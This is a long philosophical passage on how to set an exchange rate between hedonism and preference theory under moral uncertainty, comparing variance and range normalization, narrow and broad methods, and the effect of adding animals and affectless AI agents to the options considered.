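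Measuring the gain on a theory requires a unit, and each theory's unit is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the same scale to measure the gain and determine the choice. They prove that, under this requirement and their other assumptions, variance normalization is the only method that gives every theory equal influence.

Two of the assumptions are mainly technical. The probabilities of different scores must vary smoothly, and the chance of changing a decision must have a suitable bound. The other three assumptions describe someone who knows very little:

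- Before considering the theories, she has no reason to expect one option to score higher than another.
- She gives some probability to almost every pattern of scores.
- The probability that an option is available in a choice does not depend on which other options are available.

Someone who is unsure only between hedonism and preference theory knows much more than this. She knows that both theories rank a holiday far above a year in a prison camp, so she can expect the holiday to score higher. She also knows that certain options are often available together. For example, anyone who can burn the letters can usually show them to Nora instead.

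This matters because, in the proof, every gap between options counts as a possible source of influence. Suppose we add the prison camp to Nora's four options, with a score of −100 on hedonism and −50 on preference theory. Variance normalization now gives a rate of about 1.87 instead of 1. If her credence in preference theory is 0.4, this changes her best choice from the beach to the family history. Yet the two theories don't disagree about the camp, and no shift of credence between them could lead her to choose it.

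A defender could reply that voting power is meant to ignore how people actually vote. We give citizens equal votes without checking whose votes are likely to be decisive. Similarly, a rule for handling uncertainty should perhaps be fair to theories in general, before we know which of them a person will take seriously. This is a reasonable defence of variance normalization as a general policy, but it gives less support to the particular rate for hedonism and preference theory, because we know a good deal about how those theories score the options.

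### Can we be unfair to a theory?

Even if one of these formal arguments works, somebody could reject the principle behind it, because it's odd to think that we could be unfair to a theory rather than a person. MacAskill and colleagues observe that being unfair to Kantianism could at most mean having too low a credence in it, not giving it too little weight in a calculation that uses the right credence. On this view, if little is at stake in a choice according to some theory, we should represent the stakes as small, even if the theory then rarely affects what we do.

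Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow that this objection may hold when the aim is to state how theories really compare. But they think equal say clearly matters for the other two aims, limiting a theory's influence and providing a usable scale. In those cases, it can matter for reasons other than fairness to the theory. Sophie's family would die because of a theory in which she has almost no credence, which is bad for her and her family whether or not anyone has been unfair to utilitarianism.

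The objection also assumes that stakes can be compared between hedonism and preference theory, which may not be true. We can say that much less is at stake in a dull afternoon than in a month of severe pain according to hedonism, because that compares two scores within the same theory. But to say that less is at stake in the afternoon according to hedonism than according to preference theory, we would first need an exchange rate between them. Someone like Beth, who has no rate to start from, cannot misrepresent hedonism's stakes relative to those of preference theory, though someone like Abel could.

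### Does normalization ignore the stakes?

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that normalization avoids fanaticism only by making the decision rule insensitive to differences in moral stakes. Baker imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's view that comfortable people should give up a great deal to help others and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski* whose main teaching is to take it easy. Intuitively, she should spend much more of her time and money on helping others than on bowling, but normalization gives the two outlooks equal influence.

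Suppose helping is better than bowling by 1,000 on Singer's view, and bowling is better than helping by 1 on Dudeism. Normalizing within this one choice makes the two gaps the same size. If she has equal credence in the two views, the options tie, and if her credence in Dudeism rises to 51 percent, she should go bowling.

One reply is to measure spread over many choices rather than within each one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour this approach, partly because it lets the stakes on a theory vary from one decision to another. Suppose Nora has a painful illness, and painkillers would spare her 500 hedonic units of pain. On balance she prefers to go without them and keep a clear head, by 2 preference units. If we normalize within this choice and her credences are equal, the options tie. If we instead normalize over all her choices, and the standard deviation is 4 on each theory, the painkillers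 are better by 125 standard deviations on hedonism and worse by only half of one on preference theory, so she should take them.

This reply does not fully answer Baker, because Dudeism implies that little is at stake in any choice. Normalizing over all choices would still scale up its small differences to match Singer's. Baker also discusses amplified theories, such as a version of hedonism that ranks all options exactly as hedonism does but on which everything matters ten times as much. Normalization gives ordinary and amplified hedonism the same scores, so anyone who thinks they are different theories must accept that normalization ignores a real difference.

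A defender can also point out that other ways of avoiding fanaticism have similar drawbacks. Baker considers applying a bounded function to choice-worthiness, so that very large values level off, but shows that this can make large differences count for little. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.49 in a theory on which one option is better by 100,000, and 0.51 in a theory on which the alternative is better by 10,000. With a bound of 100, both gaps shrink to about 100, so the theory with the higher credence decides the choice. The function also needs scores already on a common scale, so it could not set an exchange rate between hedonism and preference theory.

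Szabo and colleagues propose ranking actions by their median score, weighted by credence, or by an average that leaves out the most extreme scores. They acknowledge that these methods are less sensitive to stakes. If one theory has more than half the credence, the median ignores every other theory. With only two theories, their trimmed average either ignores the less likely one or equals ordinary expected choice-worthiness.

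Baker thinks the difficulty favours approaches with a different structure, such as following one's favourite theory or letting imaginary delegates for each theory bargain. But the favourite-theory approach also implies that someone with a 51 percent credence in Dudeism should go bowling, so it is no improvement on this point.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) tries to keep sensitivity to stakes without fanaticism. Makins describes a lottery winner who could give money to an effective malaria charity or to family. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory that scores the charity 1,000 and the family 10, and 0.6 in a theory that scores the charity 40 and the family 60. The expected scores are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family. Normalizing the scores within this choice would instead favour the family, by 0.6 to 0.4.

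Makins would have the winner ask how much she would want each option if a given theory were true, and use the strength of those desires in place of the theories' scores. The desires all belong to one person, so they are already on a common scale. They can reflect that much more is at stake on one theory than on another, but they need not be as extreme as a fanatical theory's scores. If a person would not care 10^100 times as much about lying even if the near-absolutist view were true, she need not act as though she would.

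Makins's approach, applied to welfare, would set the exchange rate by how much a person would care about pleasure if hedonism were true and about satisfied preferences if preference theory were true. This might suit Nora when she plans her own summer. It seems less suitable when Tom chooses for Nora, or when a donor chooses between a person and a hen, because the weight of somebody else's suffering would depend on how much the decision-maker cared. Makins replies that such a decision-maker may be open to moral criticism without being irrational. But Tom wants to know what he should do for Nora, and he can't learn that from a rate that depends on how much he cares about her.

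Baker's objection is also weaker for hedonism and preference theory than for Singer's view and Dudeism. We find it obvious that more is at stake on Singer's view than on Dudeism, which suggests that we can roughly compare the two without normalizing them. Hedonism and preference theory both usually imply that torture is terrible for a person and that a dull afternoon is a minor matter. Normalizing them therefore does not remove any clear difference in overall stakes, at least in choices about people.

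## Over which options should spread be measured?

The verdict on Nora's painkiller decision depended on whether we measured each theory's spread within that one decision or over all her decisions. Narrow normalization measures spread within one decision at a time, so it rescales the theories for every new decision. Lockhart's principle is a narrow method. Broad normalization measures spread over all the decisions a person might face, so it gives a single rate for all of them. The terms come from Sen.

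### Normalizing within each decision

Narrow normalization is easy to use, because Nora only has to score the options in front of her. But in a choice between two options, it discards everything about the theories except how each one ranks the two. Whichever measure of spread we use, rescaling makes the gap between the options the same size on every theory that ranks one above the other, so the decision becomes a vote among the theories, weighted by credence.

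*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses this to prove that every narrow method can give recommendations that go round in a circle. The proof imagines someone with credence in three theories, R, S and T:

| Option | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Between A and B, she should choose B, which scores higher on R and T (total credence 0.7). Between B and C, she should choose C, which scores higher on R and S (0.7). But between C and A, she should choose A, which scores higher on S and T (0.6). These choices form a cycle, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count as a reason to reject narrow methods, though perhaps not a decisive one.

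A cycle like this needs at least three theories. If Tom is unsure only between hedonism and preference theory, then under narrow normalization he should follow the likelier one in every choice between two options, and this cannot lead him in a circle. But his choices can still be inconsistent. Suppose his credence in preference theory is 0.55. When he can burn the letters, tell Nora the outline or show her everything, the rate is 2, and telling her the outline scores highest, with 18.3 hedonic units against 17.8 for showing her everything and 16.8 for burning them. Then a solicitor takes the letters into safekeeping, so Tom can still show them to Nora but can't burn them. The two remaining options differ by 6 on hedonism and 2 on preference theory, so the rate rises to 3, and showing her everything now scores higher, by 22.2 to 21.6. Under narrow normalization, then, Tom should change what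 he tells Nora because he has lost an option he was not going to take.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give more weight to the problem that arose with Singer's view and Dudeism, which is that narrow methods cannot treat a decision as mattering more on one theory than on another. On these methods, if Nora's credence in hedonism is 0.51, she should not spend even one dull hour at a printer's to publish the family history, however much she wants it published, unless seeing it in print would give her pleasure.

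### Normalizing over all decisions

In the broad method that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer, we measure a theory's spread within each set of options that a person might face. We then average these spreads, weighting each set by the probability of facing it. Suppose that Nora faces only two kinds of decision, each with two options. In an everyday decision, one option is more pleasant, but she wants the other more. In a painkiller decision, she chooses between relief and a clear head.

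| Kind of decision | Probability | Gap on hedonism | Gap on preference theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Painkillers | 0.1 | 82 | 2 |

The average range is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 82 = 10 on hedonism and 2 on preference theory, so broad range normalization gives a rate of 5. The standard deviation of two options is half the gap between them, so the variances on hedonism are 1 and 1,681, which average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,681 = 169. Preference theory's variance is always 1. The square roots are 13 and 1, so variance normalization gives a rate of 13. At either rate, if Nora has equal credence in the two theories, she should do what she wants in everyday decisions and take the painkillers when she is in pain.

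Sepielli suggested a simpler broad method, which measures spread over all conceivable options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject it partly because, on many moral theories, the value of an option depends on the alternatives. For example, saving one drowning child is admirable if nobody else is in the water, but much less so if one could as easily have saved two. This objection is weaker for welfare theories, because hedonism and preference theory usually give an outcome the same score whatever the alternatives.

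A broad method also needs probabilities for the different option sets. If it uses the person's current credences, which are the obvious choice, the rate changes as she learns about her life. Suppose Nora comes to expect that half of her decisions will be about painkillers. Hedonism's average variance then rises to 841 and its square root to 29, and the variance-based rate rises from 13 to 29, even though she has learned only about her health and not about how pleasure compares with preference.

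This can also upset her plans. Suppose Nora could move to the coast, which would bring her 40 hedonic units but frustrate her wish, worth 2 preference units, to stay in the family home. She knows that the damp air would hurt her joints, which the 40 units already take into account, and that half of her later decisions would then be about painkillers. At present she expects to stay, and the rate is 13 hedonic units per preference unit. Her wish is therefore worth 26 hedonic units and, with equal credence in the two theories, she should move. Once she has moved, the rate is 29, her wish is worth 58 hedonic units, and she should regret the move. She can foresee all this before she goes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think problems like this count against using current credences, although their formal arguments would still work with current credences.

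Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the person's fundamental prior instead, meaning the probabilities she would assign before having any evidence. These do not change as she learns, so the rate does not change either. Some philosophers think a person's prior is just a psychological fact about her, while others think reason constrains what it should be. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take no side, and accept that people with different priors may have different rates.

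They concede that broad methods are much harder to use than narrow ones, because a person would need to know roughly where an option falls among all the options she might face, and often she has very little idea. They reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, and that people might do better to follow a simpler rule in practice.

This answer is not much help to Tom, who needs a rate he can use. He could use a stand-in for the prior, such as a sample of ordinary human choices, but it's not clear that this sample would approximate the prior. Someone with no evidence does not know that she is human, or that most of her decisions will be about work, holidays and family, so her prior would presumably cover decisions that affect many kinds of beings.

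### Why the rate has to depend on other options

Tom's change of mind after the solicitor's visit violated a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the comparison between two options should not depend on any third option. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on normalization with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, states in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no normalization method can satisfy this condition together with two others:

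- **Pareto:** if one option scores higher than another on every theory, the method ranks it higher.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single theory settles every decision regardless of how the options score on the others.

Armstrong gives no proof, but the claim fits a result about voting. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining voters' rankings satisfies all three conditions for every possible set of rankings. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) apply his theorem to moral theories in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Theories that score options contain more information than rankings, so one might hope that the theorem does not apply to them.

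Arrow's theorem still applies to the theories' scores if each theory's unit is arbitrary. Suppose we want to compare burning the letters with showing them to Nora, using only the scores of those two options. We could equally write preference theory's 3 and 8 as 0 and 1, or as 0 and 1,000, so the only information left is that showing them scores higher, as in a ranking. Sen proved a version of this in 1970, in the book where he also questioned the zero-one rule.

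The favourite-theory approach satisfies Pareto and independence, but only by letting one theory determine every decision. Someone like Abel, who already knows how the goods compare, can satisfy all three conditions because his units are not arbitrary. People without that knowledge have to let other options affect the comparison.

Broad normalization also makes rankings depend on other options, but in a less troubling way than narrow normalization. Once a fixed prior has set the rate, Tom's ranking of the outline and the full story stays the same whether or not he can burn the letters. The ranking still depends on all the other decisions that the prior covers, and a different prior could reverse it.

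The rate can also depend on how finely we divide the options. Nora's four options for the summer gave a rate of 1. If we count a hundred equally good beaches as separate options, the variance-based rate rises to about 1.24, while the range-based rate stays at 1. Armstrong counts this in favour of range normalization, because it is the only one of the five methods he compares that such copies never affect. Giving options probability weights solves part of the problem, because a hundred beaches can share the weight that one beach had. But Gustafsson points out that when a genuinely additional option duplicates an existing one, the two together have more weight than the original had alone.

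Armstrong worries more about irrelevant information. He measures spread over complete plans, each of which specifies what to do in every situation. Suppose a coin toss determines Nora's next choice. On heads, only 10 hedonic units are at stake, and on tails, only 10 preference units. The two theories have the same variance over her four plans, so the rate is 1. Now suppose that, on tails, she learns of her choice from a note that is equally likely to be in blue or black ink. She then has eight plans, including some in which she satisfies her preference with only one of the ink colors. These plans fall in the middle of preference theory's scale, so its variance halves and the rate rises to about 1.41, although neither theory gives the ink any importance.

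Range normalization avoids this problem. So does variance normalization under the broad method of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, because it averages the variance within each option set. The blue-ink and black-ink choices each have a probability of a quarter, and together they contribute as much as the original tails choice did.

### Choosing the states for a learning agent

Ecoffet and Lehman built software agents that divide their credence between moral theories, and had to decide what to measure spread over. They trained the agents on simple versions of the trolley problem by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by numerical scores. In the basic version, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a deontological theory counts only those the agent harms by acting.

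Philosophers writing about variance normalization did not specify which situations to measure variance over when an agent makes a series of choices. Ecoffet and Lehman averaged it over the situations that the agent encounters while following its own policy. This is circular, because the policy affects which situations arise, which affects the variances, which in turn affect the policy. Ecoffet and Lehman found that the variances stabilized in all their experiments, but they also constructed a case in which the variances never would.

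One of their experiments added a "doomsday" action that would harm a great many people. It was the worst option on both theories, scoring −300 on the utilitarian one and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but adding it made the agent much less likely to divert the trolley. A simplified calculation for a single decision shows why. Suppose there are five people on the main track. Diverting the trolley scores −1 on both theories, and doing nothing scores −5 on the utilitarian theory and 0 on the deontological one. With only these two options, the agent should divert the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 percent. Adding the doomsday action raises the utilitarian standard deviation to about 140 and the deontological one to about 4.5. The utilitarian gap of 4 between the two ordinary options is now tiny relative to the utilitarian standard deviation, so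 the agent should divert the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 89 percent.

The designers could delete the doomsday action here, but they note that it isn't obvious how to identify irrelevant options in more complicated cases. They also tried a system in which a separate sub-agent for each theory casts votes from a limited budget. The doomsday action had no effect on that system. But in single decisions its choices didn't depend on how much was at stake, and it almost never chose a compromise between the theories.

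Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, have since proposed letting the situation affect the credences. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a scarce supply of insulin or an unconscious patient. The robot has too little time to predict reliably how many people the insulin would save, so they lower its credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient. Each option then has its own set of credences.

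They prove that a broad class of such methods can violate the Pareto condition. In one example, a robot can save either some insulin or a patient. Saving the insulin scores 1 on one version of utilitarianism and 4 on another, while saving the patient scores 0 and 3. But the robot's credences in the two versions differ by option. They are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient. The credence-weighted totals are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient even though saving the insulin is better on both versions.

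Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it may be acceptable. That is hard to believe, because the robot knows that the patient is the worse choice whichever theory is true. If its predictions about the insulin are unreliable, it could lower the insulin's expected score on each theory without changing its credences.

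Szabo and Modgil also describe a case in which a new option changes a credence. A self-driving car in a narrow tunnel can swerve sharply, which would save three pedestrians but probably kill its passenger. In a wider tunnel, it could instead scrape along the wall, with less risk to the passenger but possibly more harm overall. They argue that the extra option makes the sharp swerve heroic and no longer required, and that this should lower one's credence in the utilitarian recommendation to swerve. Changing credences in this way may be reasonable for theories about what we are obliged to do. It is less plausible for theories of welfare, because a third way to spend the summer gives Nora no evidence about whether pleasure makes her life go well.

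### Consistency and protection from extreme theories

Narrow normalization has the clear advantage of protecting against fanaticism. In a choice between two options, a theory with 1 percent credence can never outweigh a theory with 99 percent. The broad method gives less protection. In the earlier painkiller example, relief was better by 125 standard deviations on hedonism and worse by half of one on preference theory. With only 1 percent credence in hedonism, the weighted gaps are 1.25 and about 0.5, so under the broad method Nora should still take the painkillers.

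Equalizing average variance limits how much a theory can dominate a rare kind of decision. Suppose each theory has an average variance of 1, and a certain kind of decision has a probability of one in a million. A theory's variance in that decision can be at most a million, so its standard deviation can be at most 1,000. Against a theory with a standard deviation of 1, it could settle the decision with a credence of about one in a thousand. Range normalization sets a weaker limit, because a theory's range in that decision could be a million times its average range, so a credence of about one in a million could be enough.

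Philosophers who favour normalization have defended both approaches. MacAskill and Ord, with Cotton-Barratt, prefer broad normalization in their article. But Baker reports that *Moral Uncertainty*, which MacAskill and Ord wrote with Bykvist in the same year, tentatively defends measuring spread over the options available in the situation.

Gustafsson has the strongest argument against measuring spread over only the available options. Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to read a new argument. She expects it to raise her credence in one theory to 0.6, but she doesn't know which. She will then have a balanced option, which scores 4 on both theories, and a lopsided option, which scores 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other.

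Under narrow normalization, she takes the lopsided option favored by whichever theory the argument supports. If hedonism is true, the argument has a 60 percent chance of supporting it and a 40 percent chance of supporting preference theory, so her expected score on hedonism is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, her expected score on preference theory is also 3.4 if that theory is true. Always taking the balanced option would give her 4 on both, so she can see in advance that it is the better plan whichever theory is true.

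Her options depend on what the argument supports, which might seem contrived. Gustafsson avoids this in another version, where a separate random event determines which theory the lopsided option favours. That option scores 7 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, while the balanced option scores 6 on both. With the same credences, narrow normalization leads to an expected score of 5.3 on each theory, while always taking the balanced option gives 6.

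Gustafsson considers several replies. Nora could choose a plan before reading the argument and stick to it, but then she would be ignoring new evidence about which theory is true. It is also unclear why she should defer to a choice made at that moment rather than at any other. She could instead measure spread over all the plans available at the start. This would lead her to the balanced option, but what she should do now would then depend on options she can no longer reach.

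A fixed exchange rate avoids the problem. At a rate of 1, Nora compares 3.4 with 4 after reading the argument and takes the balanced option either way. At any fixed rate, all her choices maximize the same weighted total, so they cannot leave her worse off on both theories. Gustafsson accepts this and suggests that maximizing expected value at a constant rate may be our best approach to moral uncertainty, even if the rate is somewhat arbitrary.

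His argument about sequences therefore does not affect broad normalization with a fixed prior, but he also objects to the prior itself. He finds it implausible that what a person should do now could depend on probabilities she held in the past. He also cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that MacAskill and colleagues never justify their probability measure and add it only because their theory needs it. A defender could reply that a measurement scale does not have to reflect a person's current beliefs, any more than a metre has to reflect her height. This answers the objection about past probabilities, but it doesn't explain why this scale is the right one.

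### Theories without limits

Broad methods also have trouble with theories on which there is no limit to how good or bad an option can be. On most versions of hedonism, however good a life is, another pleasant day would make it better. There is therefore no best option among all possible options, and hedonism's range over them is undefined. Gustafsson makes this point about total utilitarianism and adds that its variance is undefined too. Derek Shiller objects on the same grounds to scaling theories by their best outcomes.

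Whether welfare has limits under preference theory depends on the version. If welfare is the sum of satisfied preferences, someone can always gain more by acquiring and satisfying another preference. If it is the proportion of preferences satisfied, it runs only from 0 to 1. Combining this second version with unlimited hedonism would make the exchange rate infinite, so the smallest gain in preference satisfaction would outweigh any amount of pain and hedonism would have no influence.

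Averaging over finite option sets avoids some of these problems, because each set has a best and a worst option. But the average can still be infinite if extreme decisions are not rare enough. Suppose Nora faces one of a series of increasingly extreme decisions, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the gap on hedonism starts at 2 and doubles each time, every decision adds 1 to the average range, so the average is infinite. If the gap starts at 1.5 and grows by half each time, the average range is 3, but the average variance is still infinite because it depends on the squares of the gaps. Extreme decisions must therefore be rarer for variance normalization to work than for range normalization. Baker says that MacAskill and colleagues allow variance normalization only when the number of options is finite.

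Baker denies that every reasonable theory has limits, citing Bradley Monton's argument that we can always imagine one more orphan whom our decision would help, and that this child's welfare matters as much as any other's. Even people who think every reasonable theory has limits are unlikely to be certain of it, so they probably have some credence in a theory without limits.

Even if hedonism has limits, a range-based rate depends on where they are. If we learned that the best and worst possible experiences were twice as far apart as we thought, hedonism's range over all possible options would double, and so would the rate. Nora's wish to finish the family history would then count for twice as much against the pleasure of the beach, although nothing about the history or the beach had changed.

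## What happens to the rate when animals and AI agents are added?

Nora's four options for the summer gave a rate of 1 hedonic unit per preference unit. With the walking trip cancelled and a credence of 0.6 in preference theory, she should finish the family history (c) rather than take the beach holiday (b). All four options affected only her own welfare. She could also spend the summer helping animals or AI agents. If we score those options by the welfare of everyone they affect, the spread of each theory's scores changes, which changes the rate and can change her choice between b and c.

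### Adding options to Nora's list

Option e is a summer spent helping a group of AI agents finish a project. The agents feel nothing, so hedonism scores the option 0, but finishing the project satisfies their goals, so preference theory scores it 40. Option f is a summer spent treating sick hens. Hedonism scores it 40 for the suffering it relieves, and preference theory scores it 0 because we assume for now that hens have no preferences that count. We ignore how Nora would feel about e and f, and weight all the options equally.

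| Options counted | Hedonism: range, standard deviation | Preference theory: range, standard deviation | Rate by range | Rate by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's four | 10, 4.24 | 10, 4.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Nora's four and e (AI agents) | 10, 4.49 | 40, 14.12 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Nora's four and f (hens) | 40, 14.12 | 10, 4.49 | 4 | 3.14 |
| All six | 40, 13.74 | 40, 13.74 | 1 | 1 |

With e on the list, preference theory's scores are 0, 4, 10, 10 and 40, with a mean of 12.8, a variance of 199.36 and a standard deviation of 14.12. Hedonism's scores are 0, 10, 4, 10 and 0, with a mean of 4.8, a variance of 20.16 and a standard deviation of 4.49. The rate is 4.49 divided by 14.12, or 0.32.

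The rate returns to 1 with all six options only because e and f have matching scores. If treating the hens were worth 80 hedonic units instead of 40, the rate with all six would be 2 under range normalization and 2.06 under variance normalization, so the effects of adding animals and AI agents don't always cancel out.

Adding beings with strong preferences makes each preference unit count for less, because preference theory's scores are now divided by a larger spread. This affects Nora's preferences and those of the agents themselves. At the old rate of 1, the agents' project would have an expected choice-worthiness of 0.6 × 40 = 24 hedonic units. Including the project in the spread lowers the range-based rate to 0.25 and the project's expected choice-worthiness to 6 units.

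Nora's own choice changes as well. The family history beats the beach only above a break-even rate of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and both new rates are below it. At 0.25 the beach wins by 4.6 to 3.1, and at 0.32 by about 4.8 to 3.5. So Nora should go to the beach because of a project she isn't considering, run by agents that neither option affects. If her credence in preference theory were 0.4, the break-even rate would be 1.5. Adding the agents would then leave her choice the same, but adding the hens would move her from the beach to the history.

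The score of 0 for the hens on preference theory is probably too low, because a hen in pain presumably wants the pain to stop. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, St. Jules argues that chickens probably do have preferences of a kind that matters. The evidence includes an experiment in which pigs learned to press one lever when a drug made them anxious and to alternate between two levers when they were calm. They then responded the same way to anxiety in general, which suggests that they could recognize the state itself. St. Jules knows of no such experiment with birds. If preference theory gave the hens' treatment a score of 20, the rate with e left out would be 2 by range and about 2.09 by variance. With a score of 40, it would be 1. So adding animals changes the rate a lot only if relieving their suffering does much more for their pleasure than for their preferences.

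### How likely and how extreme the new option is

So far, each option on the list has had the same weight. Now give one new option a probability p, and shrink the old options' weights so that they add up to 1 − p. If the new option scores M on some theory, that theory's new variance is

new variance = (1 − p) × old variance + p × (1 − p) × (M − old mean)²

The first part is the old variance with its reduced weight, and the second comes from the distance between the new option and the old mean. For the AI agents' project, p is 1/5, M is 40 and the old mean is 6, so preference theory's new variance is 0.8 × 18 + 0.16 × 34², which is again 199.36.

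Under range normalization over a single list, the rate does not depend on p. Preference theory's scores run from 0 to 40 and the rate is 0.25 whether the agents' project has a probability of one in five or one in a million. Under variance normalization, the rate falls gradually as p rises, and Nora should switch to the beach once p exceeds about 2 percent.

For a small p and a large M, the new option adds roughly p × M² to the variance. Suppose it benefits a million agents by one preference unit each and has a probability of one in a million. It adds only about 1 to preference theory's average score, but about a million to that theory's variance. Preference theory's standard deviation is then about 1,000, hedonism's is still about 4.24, and the rate is about 0.004. At that rate, Nora should write the family history only if her credence in preference theory is above about 99.6 percent. Range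 normalization does even worse here, with a rate of 0.00001.

Putting all the options on a single list simplifies the broad method that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend, which averages the spread over separate option sets. Suppose that Nora has her original four options in 80 percent of her decisions, and in the other 20 percent she chooses between helping the agents and doing nothing, which differ by 40 preference units. The average variance is 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 on hedonism and 14.4 + 0.2 × 400 = 94.4 on preference theory, so the rate is 0.39, compared with 0.32 with the single list. The average ranges are 8 and 16, so the range-based rate is 0.5, compared with 0.25.

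Under this method, range normalization does take account of probability. If Nora has a one-in-a-million chance of a decision with a million preference units at stake, this adds only 1 to preference theory's average range, and the rate is about 0.91. The variance-based rate is about 0.008, because squaring the gap far outweighs its low probability. Range normalization was the more vulnerable of the two on a single list, but when we average over option sets, variance normalization is far more vulnerable to rare decisions with enormous stakes. Averaging also means that agents affect the rate only through those of Nora's possible decisions that could help or harm them.

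### Building agents, learning of them and listing them

"Adding AI agents" could mean that a company builds agents with goals, that Nora learns such agents exist, or that we add an option affecting them to the list we use to calculate the rate. Each of these can happen without the others, and which of them changes the rate depends on where the options' weights come from.

| Source of the weights | A company builds agents | Nora learns of them | We list their project |
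|---|---|---|---|
| A written list, equally weighted | No change | No change | 1 → 0.32 |
| Nora's current credences | No change | 0.90 → 0.39 | No change |
| A fixed prior | No change | No change | No change |

The figures are for variance normalization. In the middle row, Nora at first expects 1 percent of her decisions to be about whether to help the agents or do nothing, then raises this to 20 percent after reading news about AI. The rate passes her break-even point when her estimate reaches just over 5 percent. News about AI can therefore give her a reason to go to the beach, even if it contains no information about beaches, family histories or the nature of welfare.

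The fundamental prior that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose avoids this. If Nora's prior gives a probability of 20 percent to decisions about affectless agents, her rate is 0.39 both before and after anyone builds such agents. The rate of 1 that we calculated from her four options was then a poor estimate, because the sample left out a fifth of the cases. Adding the agents' project to her options corrects the estimate without changing the rate.

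If the prior is fixed, the rate therefore does not change with news about AI. But this does not make the human-only rate correct, because the prior would presumably also include agents without affect, and their weight in it is hard to estimate.

Under a fixed prior, the rate can still change if Nora learns something that changes her mind about which desires count towards welfare. That is a question about preference theory itself, so her answer affects the scores. For example, the score of 40 for the agents' project assumes that an agent can benefit from getting what it pursues even if it feels nothing.

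### Do desires without feeling count?

Many philosophers hold that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this view, software agents could have desires without any feelings, and if satisfied desires are good for whoever has them, an agent could have welfare.

Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, disputes this argument. Companies also act on goals, and there are good reasons to say that they literally have desires, but it is hard to believe that companies matter for their own sake. Counting such desires toward welfare also makes self-sacrifice hard to explain. If you leave the last slice of pizza because taking it would be bad manners, you do what you most want in the behavioural sense, yet you seem to give up something good for you. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mogensen makes the same point about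 going to a long, boring meeting. Following the philosophers L. W. Sumner and Chris Heathwood, Mogensen concludes that welfare depends only on desires that involve a positive attitude such as enthusiasm. These desires involve affect, the family of mental states that includes emotions, moods and pains.

Mogensen argues that affect may not have to be conscious, so such desires may not be limited to conscious beings. A driver who loses control of the steering may concentrate so hard on stopping the car that she notices her terror only afterwards, when she sees how deeply her nails have dug into the wheel. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to be aware of them. The faces did not change how people said they felt, but they did affect how much thirsty people poured and drank.

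Mogensen also uses a thought experiment by Shelly Kagan. A scientist on another planet captures a small robot to cut it open, and its robot mother begs him to stop. The robots are not conscious, yet cutting up the child seems wrong. Kagan concludes that agency is enough for a being to matter morally. Mogensen thinks we are moved by the robots' apparent emotion instead, since companies also have agency and we don't mind breaking them up. Mogensen admits it is hard to imagine strong emotion without imagining that somebody feels it, and asks for only modest credence in the view that unconscious emotion is enough for welfare.

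On Mogensen's account, an agent's project could score 40 even if the agent feels nothing, but only if it has something like emotion. This may exclude language models because, according to many theories, emotion involves monitoring the state of one's body, and language models generally have no body. Mogensen notes that these theories may describe only how emotion works in animals.

Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, holds that desire requires a disposition to feel. The argument starts from the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning radios on. Smithies thinks this disposition gives him no reason to turn on a radio. But wanting something for its own sake always gives a person some reason to pursue it, so the man does not really want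 the radios on. According to Smithies, he lacks any tendency to feel attracted to turning them on. Smithies adds that nothing can be good or bad for a being that has no desires, so agents without affect have no welfare, even if they make elaborate plans.

The radio case is persuasive partly because the man's habit is so isolated. An agent might have many connected goals and believe that they are worth pursuing. Smithies replies that such a belief needs to be justified by other reasons, so it cannot take the place of a desire. David Chalmers gives an example that supports the opposite view. His Vulcans are conscious beings with serious intellectual and moral goals but no positive or negative feelings, and he thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. Smithies agrees, but says it would also be monstrous to destroy a beautiful rainforest for one's convenience,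 and a rainforest has no welfare. The comparison explains why we might object to killing a Vulcan, but it does not show that being killed is no loss to the Vulcan.

If Smithies is right, preference theory scores the agents' project 0, as hedonism does, and the rate stays at 1. More generally, when we average over option sets, adding a decision in which each theory scores all the options equally doesn't change the rate. Such a decision adds nothing to either average and reduces the weight of every other decision by the same proportion.

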